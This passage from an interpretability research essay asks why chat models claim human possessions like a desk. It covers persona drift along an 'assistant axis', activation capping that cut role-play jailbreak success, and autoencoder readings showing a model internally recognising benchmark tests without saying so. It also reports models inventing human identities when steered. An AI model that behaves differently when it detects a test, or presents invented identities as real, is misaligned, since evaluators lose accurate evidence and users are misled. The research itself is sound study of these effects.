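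Berg and colleagues also acknowledge a possibility very close to the imitation account, that a model could reproduce the way people describe their experiences without representing this as role-play. Suppressing role-play features would then leave the descriptions unchanged. Likewise, a model could still produce a stock sentence about a cosy desk after those features were suppressed, and this wouldn't show that the network represented the desk as real.

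A model's claims about having experiences are a poor proxy for its claims about furniture. Developers have trained many chat models specifically to deny being conscious, so that denial could work like a script, but they may never have trained them to deny owning a lamp. People also disagree about whether an AI system could have experiences, but not about whether Llama has a desk. And a model can claim to be conscious without representing any objects or their locations.

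The prediction for furniture may even be the opposite. If role-playing a human leads a model to write that it has a desk, suppressing role-play features should make that claim rarer.

### Drifting away from the assistant

Role-play features may miss a gradual change of character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that measures how far a model has moved from its usual assistant persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in the voices of 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each character. They defined the direction as the average for the normal assistant minus the average for the characters.

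They then used other AI models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. Conversations that resembled therapy or discussed the nature of AI moved them away from it. The messages that moved them most included emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice, and demands that the model reflect on its own workings or describe what something felt like. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the reply's position on the axis.

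This fits o3's conversation as Owen, which was about whether AI systems have feelings, better than it fits Claudius, which did mostly practical work in the shop. But Claudius ran for weeks, far longer than any of these conversations, and its instructions had already given it an unusual role.

Steering is more directly relevant to invented surroundings. Lu and colleagues assigned models job roles and asked them about their identities. When Qwen was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed in China. When they steered it away from the assistant persona, it said it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, it said it was Alex Carter, a programmer with more than ten years' experience. Llama invented human and non-human identities about equally often, while Gemma invented non-human ones more often. Strong steering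 made both models' answers mystical and theatrical.

So moving a model along this axis can cause it to invent a human past. This supports the simple explanation that models claim human possessions when they slip out of the assistant persona. The result doesn't show how the network represents those possessions, because a model can move away from the persona and still represent everything it says as fiction.

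A model may also claim to have a desk without drifting from the assistant persona. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant end, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant persona seems to be built partly from human characters who would normally have an office. A researcher could test for drift by checking whether the activations move away from the assistant end before the model mentions the desk.

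The researcher could also prevent the drift and see whether the desk disappears. Lu and colleagues do this by setting a minimum, τ, for the position of the activations h along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Capping raises activations below the minimum to that level and leaves higher ones unchanged. Applying it across several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers didn't count how often the models invented rooms or possessions. If capping made the models claim to have a desk much less often, drift would be part of the cause of those claims.

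### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model can represent facts about its actual situation that it never writes down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from the method that turns activations into written descriptions. On 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being tested. They indicated this in under 1 per cent of real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

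Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the whole response if the description of even one token referred to a test, so the 26 per cent figure does not measure how confident Claude was. If tokens were independent, a rate of 0.6 per cent per token would be enough to produce it. The comparison with ordinary conversations is more informative than the figure itself.

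They also checked whether the readings changed as expected. Steering Claude towards representing the situation as a test raised the readings, and steering it the other way lowered them. Rewriting the problems to look more like real requests lowered the readings or left them unchanged. These results make it unlikely that the autoencoder's references to testing were all spurious.

Some readings may reflect the topic instead of the situation. Two of 50 internal coding conversations counted as tests, and both were about designing tests. Some descriptions of SWE-bench problems also mentioned the benchmark by name, so Claude may have partly recognised familiar material.

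Even so, these results make it risky to infer that a model is confused about where it is just because it writes about a desk. The network could represent that it is an AI system answering a test question while it writes that its coffee is getting cold. The sentence would then be closer to fiction or a false claim than to a mistaken belief. However, a network that recognises a test might not represent that it has no body, and it might not use either fact when it writes about the coffee.

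Researchers could use the autoencoder to help check this by running it on the words of a claim about a desk and looking for repeated references to fiction, pretending or being an AI. A single reference would be weak evidence, because the autoencoder's descriptions often contain invented details, such as a white jacket in one of Anthropic's examples.

### The same room in three settings

No experiment has put the same room into three settings: a user describes it as their own, a story describes it as a character's, and the assistant claims it as its own. Lampinen and colleagues came closest when they compared conversations with stories, but the conversations and stories differed in subject and wording, and neither were about a room.

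The sentences about the room, such as "My desk is under the window. The bed is behind me," should be identical in every condition. The story needs one version written by the user and one by the assistant, because chat models receive special markers showing whose turn it is. Without both versions, a probe that seemed to separate real rooms from fictional ones might only be detecting who wrote the sentence.

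A researcher could first train a probe to locate the bed after a turn in rooms that users describe, then test it on the other versions. If the probe works equally well on all of them, the network represents the layout in much the same way regardless of whose room it is. That would be evidence of a scene model for the assistant's claimed room, but it would not show whether the network represents the room as real.

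To test whether the model represents an invented room as real, the researcher could run a truth probe on "The user has a desk", "The character has a desk" and "The assistant has a desk" in every version. The text baseline matters because words like "story" reveal which version the model has read. The researcher could train the probe on rooms introduced as stories and test it on rooms introduced as scenes from a play.

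The next step is to test whether the model acts as if the desk exists. All three rooms could appear in one conversation, and the user could then ask which desks a removal firm could collect. A model that represents only the user's desk as real should list only that one. This question avoids asking the model directly about its own body, which might trigger a trained denial.

The researcher could then subtract the average activations for "desk" in the user's story from those in the user's real room, and add the difference to the activations for the assistant's desk. If the model uses this difference to represent whether something exists, it should add the assistant's desk to the removal firm's list without changing the desk's position in the room. Adding a random vector of the same size should not put the desk on the list.

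Most chat models claim to have a desk too rarely for a large experiment, so the researcher would have to write many of the claims into the assistant's turns. This is probably acceptable, because Lampinen and colleagues found similar changes whether Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation or they replayed a side written by someone else. Some of the claims should still come from the model, and a good way to get them is to invite it to share something personal in return, as Chen did.
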